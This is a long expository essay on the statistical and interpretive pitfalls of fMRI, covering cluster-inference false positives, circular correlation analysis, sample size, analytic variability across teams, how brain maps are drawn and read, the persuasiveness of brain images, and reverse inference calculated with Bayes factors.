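Researchers who did correct for multiple comparisons often used a cluster method, which calculates a minimum cluster size from assumptions about noise. Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson tested these assumptions in *Cluster failure* (2016). They took scans of 499 healthy people at rest and analysed random groups of them as if the people had been doing a task on a made-up schedule, so any "activation" was a false positive. They ran about three million of these analyses in the software packages SPM, FSL and AFNI, using common settings.

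A correct method would have found something in 5% of the analyses. Tests of individual voxels stayed at or below that rate, and were often too conservative. Cluster tests did worse, to a degree that depended on the initial cut-off a voxel must pass to count towards a cluster. At p < 0.01, FSL's default in the 2015 version of the study, the rate was often 50% or more. At p < 0.001, SPM's default, it was much closer to 5% but usually above it.

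Many researchers had also used a rule of thumb that needed no calculation, with a cut-off of p < 0.001 and a minimum cluster size of ten voxels. With nearly all of the software tested in the 2015 study, the rule produced at least one false cluster in 50% to 90% of analyses.

The cluster formulas failed because they assume that the similarity between voxels falls quickly with distance and that the noise is equally smooth all over the brain. In real scans, distant voxels are more alike than the formulas assume, and smoothness varies from place to place. As a result, the false clusters turned up most often in one region, the posterior cingulate, near the middle of the brain. Several studies finding activity in the same place is therefore less reassuring than it seems, since the same error can produce that result in all of them.

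A permutation test avoids these assumptions. To compare two groups, the researcher shuffles the group labels thousands of times, records the largest cluster after each shuffle, and accepts only clusters larger than the ones recorded in 95% of the shuffles. This worked well for comparing groups but was less reliable for testing whether a single group shows any activation, partly because breathing and heartbeat affect many people's scans in similar ways.

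The study got a lot of attention for a sentence that turned out to be wrong. In the original summary, which Gelman (2016) reproduced on his statistics blog, Eklund's team reported false-positive rates of up to 70% and said the results "question the validity of some 40,000 fMRI studies". The 40,000 figure was an estimate of the size of the entire fMRI literature. The journal at first refused to correct the sentence but then agreed, and the corrected version refers only to "a number of fMRI studies" and to weakly significant results.

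On the NISOx blog's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), Nichols worked out a rough figure for the studies with the worst problem. He multiplied the 40,000 by the proportions that contained original data, corrected for multiple comparisons, used clusters and set the first cut-off at p = 0.01 or looser:

40,000 × 0.80 × 0.59 × 0.79 × 0.24 ≈ 3,600

By the same method, he estimated that about 13,000 studies had used no correction. He didn't conclude that any of these studies were wrong, because a strong effect survives a biased test. Discover's *False-Positive fMRI Hits The Mainstream* (2016) points out that a 70% chance of at least one false positive in a map does not mean that 70% of positive results are false.

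Critics argued that the failure was already known. *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping* reports that cluster inference breaks down only when the first cut-off is lenient, as the underlying theory predicts. Others suspected that the resting people might have been doing something similar at the same moments. Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018), in *Cluster failure revisited*, tested this by giving each person a different made-up schedule, and the false-positive rates did not fall. The critics were right that the first cut-off matters most. Readers of an older paper can find it in the methods section, and a barely significant result with a first cut-off of p = 0.01 warrants caution.

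### Choosing and measuring with the same data

A different error concerns the size of an effect. In the 2000s, several well-known studies reported very strong correlations between brain activity and personality or emotion. In one, 13 people were left out of a game, and their distress correlated at 0.88 with activity in the anterior cingulate cortex.

Vul and colleagues thought such numbers were too high to be believable. Noise in a measurement weakens any correlation that involves it:

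observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Reliability is how closely a measure agrees with itself when repeated. "Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition" puts it at about 0.8 for personality scales and 0.7 for fMRI. At those reliabilities, even a perfect relationship between personality and brain activity would give an observed correlation of only about 0.75 on average. Yet many of the 274 correlations the paper collected from 55 articles were higher.

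Vul's team asked the researchers how they had calculated their correlations, and got answers about 53 of the articles. In 28 cases, the researchers had correlated the personality score with every voxel, selected the voxels with the highest correlations, and then used the same data to report the correlation in those voxels. This exaggerates any real effect and can produce an apparent effect where none exists. Vul's team simulated experiments with 10 people and 10,000 voxels of pure noise, and selected the voxels with a positive correlation at p < 0.01. With 10 people, a voxel needs a correlation above 0.71 to pass this test, and about 100 voxels will pass by chance. Averaging the selected voxels raises the correlation further, because their remaining noise cancels out.

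The error can also create differences between groups. A study of jealousy reported that activity at a spot in the insula correlated at 0.88 with jealousy in men and at −0.03 in women. But the researchers had chosen the spot because it correlated with jealousy in men, which inflated only the men's figure.

The solution is to use half the data to choose the voxels and the other half to measure the effect. Vul and colleagues urged researchers to reanalyse their old data this way.

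Their article had circulated under the title "Voodoo Correlations in Social Neuroscience", and it drew heated replies. In *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* (2009), Lieberman, Berkman and Wager objected that researchers had tested every voxel in a single step, which is valid if they correct for multiple comparisons. They argued that the reported correlations only described voxels that had already passed that test. Nichols and Poline (2009) also complained that Vul's team had cast suspicion on sound methods.

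These objections are right that a properly corrected test can establish that some correlation in a region is above zero. But they don't show that the reported size of the correlation is accurate, and size is what most readers would take from a figure like 0.88. Vul and colleagues also doubted that all the studies had corrected properly, and later work on cluster methods supports that doubt.

### How many people does a brain–behaviour link need?

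In 2022, Marek and colleagues measured the strength of such links in three combined datasets with about 50,000 people in total. They correlated brain structure and connectivity with measures such as cognitive ability and psychiatric symptoms. In the strictly cleaned data from the children's study, the median correlation was 0.01. Only 1% of correlations were above 0.06, and the largest correlation that replicated in a separate sample was 0.16, which corresponds to less than 3% of the variation between people.

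The typical brain imaging study has about 25 participants. With a sample that small, a correlation can easily be off by 0.5 in either direction, so two careful teams can reach opposite conclusions by chance. A small study can detect a weak link only when chance exaggerates it, which explains why early studies found much larger correlations than later ones. Only about 5% of the links replicated in samples of fewer than 500 people, and only 25% replicated in samples of nearly 2,000.

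Stricter thresholds did not help, because they keep only the largest observed correlations, which in small samples are the most affected by chance. A study would need about 9,500 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the strongest 1% of correlations after a Bonferroni correction.

Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023) argue in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes* that moderate samples can be enough when a model combines signals from many brain regions into one prediction. Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues (2024) found that better study design also makes brain-wide associations more replicable.

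Not every fMRI study needs thousands of volunteers. Marek's results concern differences between people, such as whether someone with a stronger connection between two regions scores higher on a test. Most brain maps compare the same people in two conditions, where effects are much larger. Twenty-five people may be enough to show that the visual cortex responds to a flashing chequerboard, but far too few to link its response to intelligence.

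### What the 70 teams found

Two teams can use good statistics at each step and still disagree. Seventy teams had the same scans of 108 people and up to 100 days to test nine hypotheses, each about activity in a particular region. For one hypothesis, 84% of the teams reported a significant result. About 6% did for each of three others, and between 21% and 37% did for each of the remaining five. On average, 20% of the teams disagreed with the majority, where the maximum possible is 50%.

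The teams' thresholded maps, the kind published in papers, looked very different. For a single hypothesis, the number of active voxels ranged from zero to tens of thousands. Among voxels that at least one team marked as active, the median overlap between two teams was between 0% and 6%, depending on the hypothesis.

The maps were much more alike before thresholding. The average correlation between two teams' unthresholded maps was between 0.18 and 0.52, and within the largest group of similar maps it was between 0.44 and 0.85. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from applying a sharp cut-off to similar numbers. With a cut-off of 3.1, a team that gets a test statistic of 3.2 in a voxel reports activity there, while a team that gets 3.0 does not.

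The teams' choices before thresholding also contributed to the variation. When the organisers applied the same threshold and the same definition of each region to all the maps, the results still varied about as much as before.

Combining the maps from all the teams gave a clearer answer. The combined maps showed significant activity for eight of the nine hypotheses, but the activity was not always in the region that the hypothesis named. The combined evidence supported four of the hypotheses.

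Researchers in the field did not expect so many negative results. The organisers ran markets in which researchers could bet on the share of teams that would report a significant finding. Outsiders predicted 69% on average and team members 60%, but the true average was less than a third.

### What has changed by 2026

Correcting an analysis is easier than it was. By 2018, researchers could run permutation tests with all three of the main software packages. They can also share unthresholded maps through NeuroVault and raw scans through OpenNeuro. *On the validity of fMRI mega-analyses using data processed with different pipelines* describes a growing supply of both. With an unthresholded map, a reader can see whether a region that is blank on the thresholded map had a result just below the cut-off or nothing at all.

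Some researchers now deliberately analyze the same data in many ways. Germani, Fromont and colleagues (2025), in *HCP Multi-Pipeline*, published the results of 24 typical procedures for 1,080 people, so that others can study which choices change a map. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* develops ways to combine such results into one and tries them on maps from 55 of the 70 teams. These methods assume that every procedure is valid. Averaging in a reversed map, like those some teams produced, would make the combined result worse.

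Sample sizes have been slower to change. In September 2021, the median study on OpenNeuro still had 23 participants. *Replication challenges in linking personality to resting-state functional connectomics* (2026) reports another failure to reproduce links between personality and brain connectivity.

### If everything in the brain affects everything else

All these repairs are meant to make significance tests more accurate. In 2010, the philosopher Colin Klein argued that even perfectly accurate tests would be poor evidence about what a brain region does. A significance test is normally used to check whether the difference between two conditions is exactly zero. But the brain is so densely connected that a change in one region has at least a tiny effect on every other. So the true difference is never exactly zero, and with enough data every voxel would become significant. A coloured patch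 would show only that the study had enough data to detect a difference there.

The best-known reply is *Significance Testing in Neuroimagery* (2012), by another philosopher, Machery. He argues that researchers in practice test whether a difference is zero or close to it. fMRI is too noisy to detect the faint effects that spread through the whole brain, so if a voxel passes the test, the difference there is probably large enough to matter. This assumes that regions involved in a task change much more than regions that are merely affected by it. Machery finds this assumption plausible but agrees that it needs more defence.

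In the online discussion of Machery's paper, Klein accepted the reply "as far as it goes" but raised two further problems. Nobody has a principled way to decide how large an effect must be to count, and large effects may not be the important ones. A region might respond strongly because it receives the result of a process elsewhere, while a few cells that control the process barely change the signal.

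Machery's reply has also weakened since 2012, because it relies on fMRI being insensitive. In the largest of Marek's datasets, with more than 32,000 people, a correlation of just 0.011 would be significant at p < 0.05, though it would account for only about one part in 8,000 of the variation between people. In a study that size, an effect can be detectable without being large enough to matter, as Klein described. Small studies avoid this problem only because they are too imprecise to detect trivial effects, and they miss many real ones for the same reason.

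Researchers can address part of Klein's objection by reporting the size and uncertainty of each effect, instead of only whether it passed a statistical test. But those estimates don't show whether a region is carrying out a process or receiving its result. To find out, researchers need other evidence, such as what happens when the region is damaged.

Klein did not think his argument discredited fMRI. According to Gomez-Lavin, he saw the images as clues to where researchers might find more evidence. Wright (2017), in *The Analysis of Data and the Evidential Scope of Neuroimaging Results*, adds that philosophers' doubts rest mostly on subtraction, which is only one of many ways to analyse the data. A researcher can also make a task harder in steps and check whether the signal follows a predicted curve, or train a decoder on some scans and test it on others. Both methods test a prediction much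 more specific than "the difference is not zero".

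## How the finished image is drawn and read

A finished statistical map is a three-dimensional grid of numbers, one for each voxel. To turn it into a picture, someone has to choose which numbers to colour, which colours to use, which slices of the brain to show and what to draw underneath. These choices don't change the numbers, but they can make two pictures of the same map look like the results of different experiments.

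### Colours, slices and the grey brain underneath

Many functional images use a colour scale that runs from dark red to bright yellow, and the researcher chooses the value at each end. A voxel with a test statistic of 4 is bright yellow on a scale from 3 to 4 but dark red on a scale from 3 to 10. A reader can therefore compare the colours in two images only after checking the scale beside each.

The colours can also stand for different quantities. The textbook chapter *Brain mapping* describes most brain maps as statistical constructions, but adds that some images display actual data values. Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Go Figure*, recommend combining the two, using the test statistic to decide which voxels to highlight and the estimated size of the BOLD change to colour them. A tiny change then gets a weak colour, even if the scanner measured it precisely.

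A page has room for only a few of the dozens of slices in a brain scan. Researchers often pick a slice that passes through the strongest result, which is sensible if they want to show where it is. But the reader can't tell from that slice whether there were results elsewhere in the brain.

The grey brain underneath usually comes from a separate anatomical scan with much finer detail. A coloured patch may therefore seem to follow a particular fold of the cortex, even though the functional data are too coarse and too heavily smoothed to locate it so exactly. The edge of the patch is only where the test statistic crosses the cut-off, so a lower cut-off makes the patch bigger.

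In a group study, the colours summarise data from many people but are drawn on an image of a single brain. Suppose that a task raises the signal in one voxel by 1% in 10 of 25 volunteers and has no effect on it in the other 15. Ignoring measurement noise, the average rise is 0.4% and its standard error is 0.1%, so the test statistic is 4 and the voxel passes a typical cut-off. The picture then shows a coloured patch where most of the volunteers had no response.

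### One bright spot or widespread colour

The cut-off has the largest effect on how a map looks. Suppose that a researcher has test statistics for nine spots in a line from the left side of the brain to the right:

| Spot, from left to right | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test statistic | 1.2 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 2.3 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Cut-off of 3.1 | – | – | – | – | – | – | colour | – | – |
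| Cut-off of 2.0 | – | colour | colour | colour | – | colour | colour | colour | – |
| Opacity if weak results fade | 15% | 46% | 88% | 55% | 4% | 60% | 100% | 65% | 20% |

With a cut-off of 3.1, the picture has one bright spot on the right, and a reader would naturally conclude that the task engages only the right side of the brain. Lowering the cut-off to 2.0 produces six coloured spots, three on each side.

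There is little evidence of a difference between the two sides. The strongest spot on the right has a test statistic of 3.6, and the matching spot on the left has 2.9. If the noise at the two spots is independent and each statistic has a standard deviation of 1, the difference between them has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4. The observed difference of 0.7 is half of that and could easily be due to chance.

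Taylor's group shows the same thing with real data from a flanker task, in which people respond to a symbol in the middle of a row and ignore the symbols around it. With a conventional threshold, one slice of the group map contained a single cluster, in a groove towards the back of the right hemisphere. When the researchers displayed the weaker results too, colour appeared across the brain, and the left side responded much like the right, but less strongly. They also drew three imaginary maps that would have produced the same single cluster. In one, the left side did the opposite of the right, in another, only the right side responded, and in the third, noise filled the slice.

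### Fading weak results instead of deleting them

Allen, Erhardt and Calhoun proposed in 2012 that researchers should fade weak results instead of hiding them. Voxels above the threshold keep their full colour and get an outline. Below it, the colour becomes more transparent as the test statistic shrinks. In the version that Taylor and colleagues use, opacity falls with the square of the statistic:

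opacity = (test statistic ÷ cut-off)²

The last row of the table shows the results of this formula with a cut-off of 3.1. The spot at 2.9 is nearly as solid as the one at 3.6, and the spot at 0.6 is almost invisible.

Fading also makes pictures less sensitive to small changes in the data. Taylor's group analysed data from 47 people in the gambling study that 70 teams had examined, then removed the participants one at a time. The faded maps looked much the same throughout, but dropping a single person reduced the number of clusters by 25% in one case and increased it by 18% in another, and one cluster disappeared and came back.

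A faded picture might also have prevented some of the confusion over the dead salmon. Bennett's team published only one figure, which showed the result before correction for multiple comparisons, and reported the blank corrected result only in the text. Taylor's group blames this for the common belief that the study discredited fMRI. The group scanned another salmon and drew the weak results as well, and the colours formed a noisy pattern unrelated to the fish's anatomy. A reader could see from such a picture that a bright cluster was probably noise, even if it had survived correction.

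Most major software packages can now draw faded maps. But only a minority of fMRI articles include figures that show results below the threshold, according to an informal estimate in *Seeing more than the Tip of the Iceberg*.

The main argument for a hard threshold is that it stops people from reading meaning into noise. In a map of 60,000 independent voxels with no real effect, about 2,700 would have a test statistic above 2 or below −2. A researcher who is free to discuss any faint patch can probably find one that suits the hypothesis, which is what corrections for multiple comparisons are supposed to prevent. Other defenders say that faint colours make papers harder to follow, or that doctors need definite regions.

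Taylor and colleagues reply that a faded map still marks the same significant regions, and that a surgeon who needs a sharp boundary can derive one from it. They suggest that researchers discuss weak results only where earlier work gives them a reason to. This is good advice, but it protects against wishful reading only if researchers name the regions they have reason to discuss before they see the map. A hard cut-off is better for reporting a test planned in advance, but readers can better judge what else was in the data from a faded map.

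### Roskies on photographs

Even a well-drawn brain image may mislead people who take it for a photograph. Roskies (2007), in *Are Neuroimages Like Photographs of the Brain?*, assumes that most non-specialists see brain images this way. She asks what makes photographs good evidence, and whether brain images share those features.

A photograph shares many visible properties with its subject, such as outline and approximate colours, but brain activity has no visible properties for an image to reproduce. Nothing in the brain lights up. The scanner detects a magnetic signal, and software turns it into colour. Nautilus traces the habit of saying that regions "light up" to the look of the pictures. Roskies accepts that the picture still gives useful indirect information about where activity took place and how far it extended.

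A photograph also depends on its subject in a way that a painting does not. If a suspect had stood somewhere else, the photograph would have been different, so a court would prefer a photograph of a crime to an identical-looking painting. Brain images depend on brain activity in a similar way. But people know roughly which changes a camera would miss, such as the suspect being replaced with a good wax model. They have no such understanding of brain images, and even experts don't know all the kinds of neural activity that could produce the same signal.

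Photographs are also independent of the photographer's beliefs. The photographer chooses the lens and the moment, but the camera records whatever is in front of it. One could say the same of a scanner. According to Roskies, photographs and brain images differ in what a viewer needs to interpret them. She calls photographs belief-transparent because people can usually understand them from what they show, and brain images belief-opaque because viewers need information that the image doesn't contain.

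Most brain images show the difference between two conditions, rather than a scene as a photograph does. To interpret a brain image, viewers need to know, among other things, what the volunteers were doing and what the researchers subtracted. The same scans of people looking at faces would produce one picture if the comparison was looking at houses and another if it was resting. Viewers also can't tell from the image which statistical test the researchers used, or whether it summarises one person or thirty. Roskies compares a group image to a multiple-exposure photograph that looks like a single shot.

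In 2008 she restated the problem in terms of inferential distance. A photograph is inferentially close to its subject because a viewer needs few assumptions to get from one to the other. A brain image seems equally close because it looks like a brain with something happening in it, but it is much further from the brain activity, since the viewer has to rely on assumptions about blood flow, the comparison task and the statistics. A table of the same test statistics would be just as far from the brain activity, but nobody would mistake it for a view of the brain.

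### Photographs need processing too

The best reply to Roskies is that images people trust, such as photographs, also depend on processing. She concedes much of this in her footnotes. Filters and film can change the colours of a photograph, the photographer's beliefs affect how it is developed, and digital editing weakens its link to the scene.

Microscopy strengthens the reply. Biologists stain tissue that would otherwise be almost transparent. Electron microscopes form images from electrons, and any colour in the published picture was added later. A viewer can't tell from the picture alone which stain the biologist used or what it sticks to, so microscope images are belief-opaque by Roskies's definition. Scientists trust them anyway, because they know what each step does and can check the result with another method.

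Researchers have begun to check fMRI by recording from electrodes inside the scanner and comparing the results with PET. National Geographic reports that the neuroscientist Martha Farah defended brain imaging against its critics partly by arguing that the methods have improved greatly since they were invented.

Roskies warns about viewers who don't know how brain images are made, and the success of microscopy doesn't give them that knowledge. The reply does show that needing processing doesn't make the images untrustworthy, but Roskies doesn't claim that it does. She calls fMRI an invaluable scientific tool.

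A good caption would help by giving the two tasks, the number of people, the threshold and the meaning of the colours, but it cannot establish that the subtraction isolated the mental process named in the caption. A biologist can test a stain on a sample whose contents are already known. Psychologists can rarely run an equivalent test, because it would need a volunteer whose mental steps they knew independently.

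### Do brain images persuade people?

Roskies worried that people would misread brain images. Many of her contemporaries also feared that the images would make people believe bad science. The evidence for this came largely from three experiments in *Seeing is believing* (McCabe and Castel, 2008).

In the first, 156 students read three invented news articles with faulty reasoning. One article claimed that watching television improves mathematical ability because television and arithmetic both activate the temporal lobe. Each student saw one article with a brain image, one with a bar graph and one with no picture. They rated on a four-point scale whether the scientific reasoning in each article made sense. Articles with a brain image received the highest ratings.

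The comparison was not entirely fair, because the bar graph showed only the total activity in the temporal lobe, while the brain images showed that the two tasks produced activity of similar shape in similar places. The images were therefore slightly better evidence that the tasks have something in common, though not that one improves the other.

The second experiment, with 128 students, compared brain images with a less familiar kind of coloured activity map to check whether people were simply impressed by complicated pictures. The brain image again did better, but the test statistic was only 1.85, which is significant at the 5% level only in a one-sided test. Such a test ignores the possibility that the other map was more persuasive.

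In the third experiment, 108 students read a real BBC article headlined "Brain Scans Can Detect Criminals". Those who saw it with a brain image agreed more strongly that brain imaging can serve as a lie detector. The image did not affect whether they thought the headline was a good summary. McCabe and Castel described all their effects as small to medium.

Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, tried to build on this work but had trouble reproducing it. They chose the BBC article, which had produced the largest effect, and ran the experiment ten times with a total of 1,971 people. Only one of the ten found a significant effect, and only just. When they combined their results with the original data, the brain image raised agreement by 0.07 points on the four-point scale (95% confidence interval 0 to 0.14), compared with 0.26 points in the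 original experiment.

A brain image beside an article has little or no influence on whether people accept the article's conclusion. Michael and colleagues also cite mock-trial research in which brain images had little or no independent effect on jurors' verdicts.

### The effect of neuroscience wording

Words about the brain have a larger effect than pictures of it. In 2008, Weisberg and colleagues asked people to rate explanations of psychological findings, some of which included irrelevant neuroscience. One finding was the "curse of knowledge", the tendency of people who know a fact to overestimate how many others know it. A good explanation was that people have trouble taking another person's point of view. A bad one merely restated the finding, by saying that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know. Some participants also read that brain scans linked the effect to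 circuits in the frontal lobe. This detail explained nothing, but it made novices and neuroscience students, though not experts, more satisfied with bad explanations.

Michael's team repeated this experiment five times. When the results were combined with the original, the neuroscience wording raised ratings of bad explanations by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale (confidence interval 0.23 to 0.57). That is nearly 7% of the scale's length, compared with just over 2% for the brain image.

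The two figures come from different tasks, however, and the BBC article was already about brain scans, so its words may have persuaded readers before they looked at the picture. *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* describes an experiment in which Fernandez-Duque and colleagues tested the effects of words and pictures separately. Participants read explanations with no neuroscience, with irrelevant neuroscience, or with irrelevant neuroscience and a brain image. The irrelevant neuroscience raised their ratings of the explanations, and the image did not raise them further.

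Even neuroscience wording doesn't always raise people's ratings of an explanation. For *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (2024), Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues had 887 biology and biochemistry students in Göttingen rate the "curse of knowledge" explanations. On a scale from −2 to 2, irrelevant neuroscience lowered the average rating of the good explanation from 0.83 to 0.28 and barely changed that of the bad one. In a follow-up online study with 430 people and a wider range of explanations, irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings mostly among people with less expertise.

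Väth and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments on laypeople. On average, neuroscience material raised ratings by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and wording had more effect than images. The effect depended on what researchers asked. With outliers excluded, it was 0.28 standard deviations for how satisfying or understandable people found an explanation, but only 0.09 for whether they were convinced by it. The failed replications supplied most of the data for the second figure, so it does not independently confirm them. Small studies with null results were also scarcer than expected, so the true average effects may be smaller.

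Brain images may have more influence when people can compare material with and without them. In one experiment that the meta-analysis discusses, a brain image raised ratings by half a standard deviation among people who had already rated similar material without one, but had no effect among people who saw the brain image first. This may help explain the results of McCabe and Castel's first two experiments, in which every student rated articles with different kinds of picture.

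Roskies based her assumption that people see brain images as photographs on informal inquiry, and none of these experiments tested it. Someone could reject an article's conclusion and still believe that the picture beside it showed one person's brain lighting up. To test the assumption, researchers would have to ask viewers what they think the colours stand for, whether a blank region was inactive, and how many people's brains they are looking at.

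## Inferring a mental process from an active region

On 11 November 2007, the *New York Times* published an opinion article about how American swing voters felt when they looked at the candidates for president. Iacoboni, Freedman and colleagues (2007), in *This Is Your Brain on Politics*, described scans of ten men and ten women, who saw photographs of the candidates, then excerpts from speeches, then the photographs again. Before and after the scan, the volunteers also answered a questionnaire in which they rated each candidate. The article repeatedly named a feeling on the strength of an active region:

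| What the voters saw | Active region | Feeling inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of Mitt Romney | Amygdala | Anxiety |
| Images of Hillary Clinton (voters who disliked her) | Anterior cingulate cortex | Mixed feelings |
| Photographs of John Edwards (voters who disliked him) | Insula | Disgust or other negative feelings |
| Photographs of Fred Thompson | Superior temporal sulcus and inferior frontal cortex | Empathy |

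Some of these conclusions went beyond what the voters had said. The article claimed that voters felt more connected to Thompson than to Rudy Giuliani, although their questionnaires showed no such difference. It also suggested that people who disliked Clinton were "battling unacknowledged impulses" to like her. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, whose director co-wrote the article, announced that the researchers "got inside voters' brains".

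Three days later, the newspaper printed *Politics and the Brain* (Aron, Badre and colleagues, 2007), a letter in which 17 neuroscientists objected that a brain region typically takes part in many mental states, so activity in one region cannot establish that someone is anxious. The amygdala, for example, also responds to arousal and positive emotions. Elizabeth Phelps, who signed the letter, later said that it responds to intense smells and sexually arousing images too, according to Miller (2008), in *Growing Pains for fMRI*. The neuroscientists also complained that the study had apparently not been peer reviewed and that the article gave too little detail for anyone to evaluate it. Martha Farah, who has defended brain imaging against other critics, compared the spots on such images to tea leaves, as quoted in Mind Hacks' *Election brain scan nonsense* (2007).

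Marco Iacoboni told Miller that the criticism was hypocritical, because most of his critics made the same kind of inference in their own work. Russell Poldrack, who had drafted the letter, agreed that they did. In their 2004 paper *What Can Neuroimaging Tell Us About the Mind?*, he and Anthony Wagner, another signatory, had recommended such inferences as a way for imaging to inform psychology, though only for brain structures that researchers already understood well. Both sides therefore accepted that an active region can be evidence of a mental process, but they disagreed about how strong that evidence was.

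### Forward and reverse inference

Forward inference goes from a mental process to brain activity. Researchers give people a task that should engage the process, such as reading words, and look for the regions that respond. Most brain mapping works this way. Henson (2006) uses the term for deciding between theories by comparing patterns of activity, but most later authors use it for the step from process to region.

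Reverse inference means inferring a mental process from brain activity. Poldrack gives two examples in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006). In the first, a brain region called the dorsal striatum became active when people playing an economic game punished players who had cheated. Other studies had linked the striatum to reward, so the researchers concluded that punishing cheats is rewarding. In the second, a team scanned mother rats and found more activity in the striatum when the mothers suckled their pups than when they received cocaine. The team concluded that suckling was more rewarding than cocaine. Poldrack adds that nearly every imaging paper, including his own, uses reverse inference to explain unexpected patches of activity.

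Reverse inference is deductively invalid. "If the process occurs, the region is active" does not imply "if the region is active, the process occurs". Clouds likewise do not guarantee rain, but they are still evidence of it. In Poldrack's example, it rains on 20% of days, 30% of days are cloudy, and it never rains without clouds. Seeing clouds therefore raises the probability of rain from 20% to 67%.

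### Calculating the strength of the evidence

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a process took place, given that a region was active:

P(process | active) = P(active | process) × P(process) ÷ [P(active | process) × P(process) + P(active | no process) × P(no process)]

P(process) is the prior, the probability a researcher would assign to the process before looking at the scan. P(active | process) is how often the region is active in tasks that use the process, which is what forward inference estimates. P(active | no process) is how often the region is active in tasks that do not use the process.

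Suppose that a region is active in 60% of tasks that use a process and in 20% of tasks that don't. If the process was as likely as not beforehand, the result is

0.6 × 0.5 ÷ (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 75%

If the prior was only 10%, the same activity in the same region gives

0.6 × 0.1 ÷ (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.06 ÷ 0.24 = 25%

So the process probably did not take place, even though the region that is usually active during it was active. A researcher who knows only the 60% figure cannot work out either answer.

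The calculation is quicker with odds. The ratio of 60% to 20%, called the Bayes factor, is 3. Multiplying the prior odds by 3 turns even odds into 3 to 1 (75%), and odds of 1 to 9 into 1 to 3 (25%). If the region were active in 60% of tasks whether or not they used the process, the Bayes factor would be 1 and the scan would provide no evidence, however bright the patch was.

The prior matters a great deal because researchers often use reverse inference to explain activity they did not expect. The prior is usually low in these cases because they did not design the task to engage the process.

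### Broca's area and language

Poldrack estimated the Bayes factor for the link between language and Broca's area, a region of the left frontal lobe that has long been associated with language. He searched BrainMap, a database that then held 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 papers, for activity within a cube 20 millimetres wide in this area.

| | Language studies | Other studies |
|---|---|---|
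| Activity in the cube | 166 | 199 |
| No activity in the cube | 703 | 2,154 |

The Bayes factor is the share of language comparisons with activity there divided by the share of other comparisons with activity there:

(166 ÷ 869) ÷ (199 ÷ 2,353) ≈ 2.3

Activity in the cube raises the probability of language processing to 69% if the prior is 50%, but to only about 20% if the prior is 10%. By a common convention, a Bayes factor below 3 is weak evidence, one between 3 and 10 is moderate, and one above 10 is strong.

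Smaller regions gave stronger evidence, with a Bayes factor of 4.5 for a cube 4 millimetres wide and 1.7 for one 40 millimetres wide. The region that researchers often equate with Broca's area has about the same volume as a 28-millimetre cube, so a report that Broca's area was active is usually weak evidence of language processing.

These figures depend on how the database classified experiments. A task counted as a language task if its designers were studying language. If volunteers in a memory experiment silently named the objects they saw, any activity in Broca's area would have counted against the link with language. The database also contains only a selection of papers, and Poldrack lists the bias this might cause as an open question.

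Some regions support much stronger inferences. Andy's Brain Book's *Appendix G*, part of an online fMRI tutorial, shows a map with a single cluster in the right motor cortex. Most imaging researchers would guess correctly that the person was moving the left hand or its fingers. Imagining the movement is one of the few alternatives. A map with activity in the anterior cingulate and both insulae is much harder to interpret, since pain, surprise and mental effort can all produce it. The op-ed inferred voters' feelings from activity in the anterior cingulate and the insula.

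### Ways to strengthen the inference

Poldrack's calculation mixes all kinds of tasks together. Some researchers surveyed in Calzavarini and Cevolani's *Abductive Reasoning in Cognitive Neuroscience* propose calculating every probability for the particular task the volunteers did. In the invented example above, the region was active in 20% of tasks that did not use the process. If that figure were only 5% among tasks like the one in the experiment, the Bayes factor would rise from 3 to 12, and a prior of 50% would rise to 92% instead of 75%.

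Restricting the comparison to the task people were doing helps researchers calculate the right probability, but it can also weaken the inference. The voters were looking at faces, and the amygdala often responds to faces. Suppose it responds to 60% of faces that make people anxious and 50% of faces that don't. The Bayes factor is then 1.2, which raises a prior of 50% to only 55%.

Other measurements can also support such an inference. Poldrack discusses a study of moral dilemmas whose researchers took activity in certain regions as a sign of emotion. They also found that people took longer to approve of acts such as pushing someone off a bridge to save several others than to reject them. The researchers attributed the delay to emotional conflict, which made their reading of the scans more plausible. A comparable check for Romney's photographs would have been to measure the voters' skin conductance,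 which usually rises with stress.

Large databases give better estimates of how selective a region is. Neurosynth, which Tal Yarkoni and colleagues introduced in 2011, automatically extracts locations of brain activity and frequently used terms, such as "pain", from more than 14,000 studies. For each voxel, it estimates how often activity appears in articles that use a term and in articles that don't.

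In 2015, Matthew Lieberman and Naomi Eisenberger used Neurosynth to argue that the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex is selective for pain. According to Calzavarini and Cevolani, the pair compared pain with three other explanations, including mental conflict, and found the highest Z-scores for pain. Yarkoni objected that they had compared the wrong numbers. They needed the probability of pain given activity in that region, but a Z-score can be high even for a weak link if enough studies report it.

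Yarkoni also pointed out that researchers study some subjects much more than others. About 3.5% of the studies concerned pain and 16% concerned memory, but Neurosynth gives every term a prior of 50% by default. Suppose that activity in a region has a Bayes factor of 4 for pain and 1.5 for memory. With equal priors, the probabilities are 80% for pain and 60% for memory. With priors of 3.5% and 16%, they are about 13% and 22%, so memory becomes the better guess. Neither set of priors is obviously right, because the number of papers on pain is not a measure of how often volunteers in a new experiment feel it.

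The philosopher Edouard Machery avoids prior probabilities by comparing only how well rival hypotheses predict the activity. If the amygdala is active in 60% of tasks that cause anxiety and 10% of tasks that cause boredom, activity there favours anxiety over boredom by 6 to 1. If it is also active in 50% of tasks that cause excitement, the same activity favours anxiety over excitement by only 1.2 to 1. This method works well when psychologists have already narrowed the possibilities to two. It cannot show that either is likely, because the true explanation may be a third that nobody considered.

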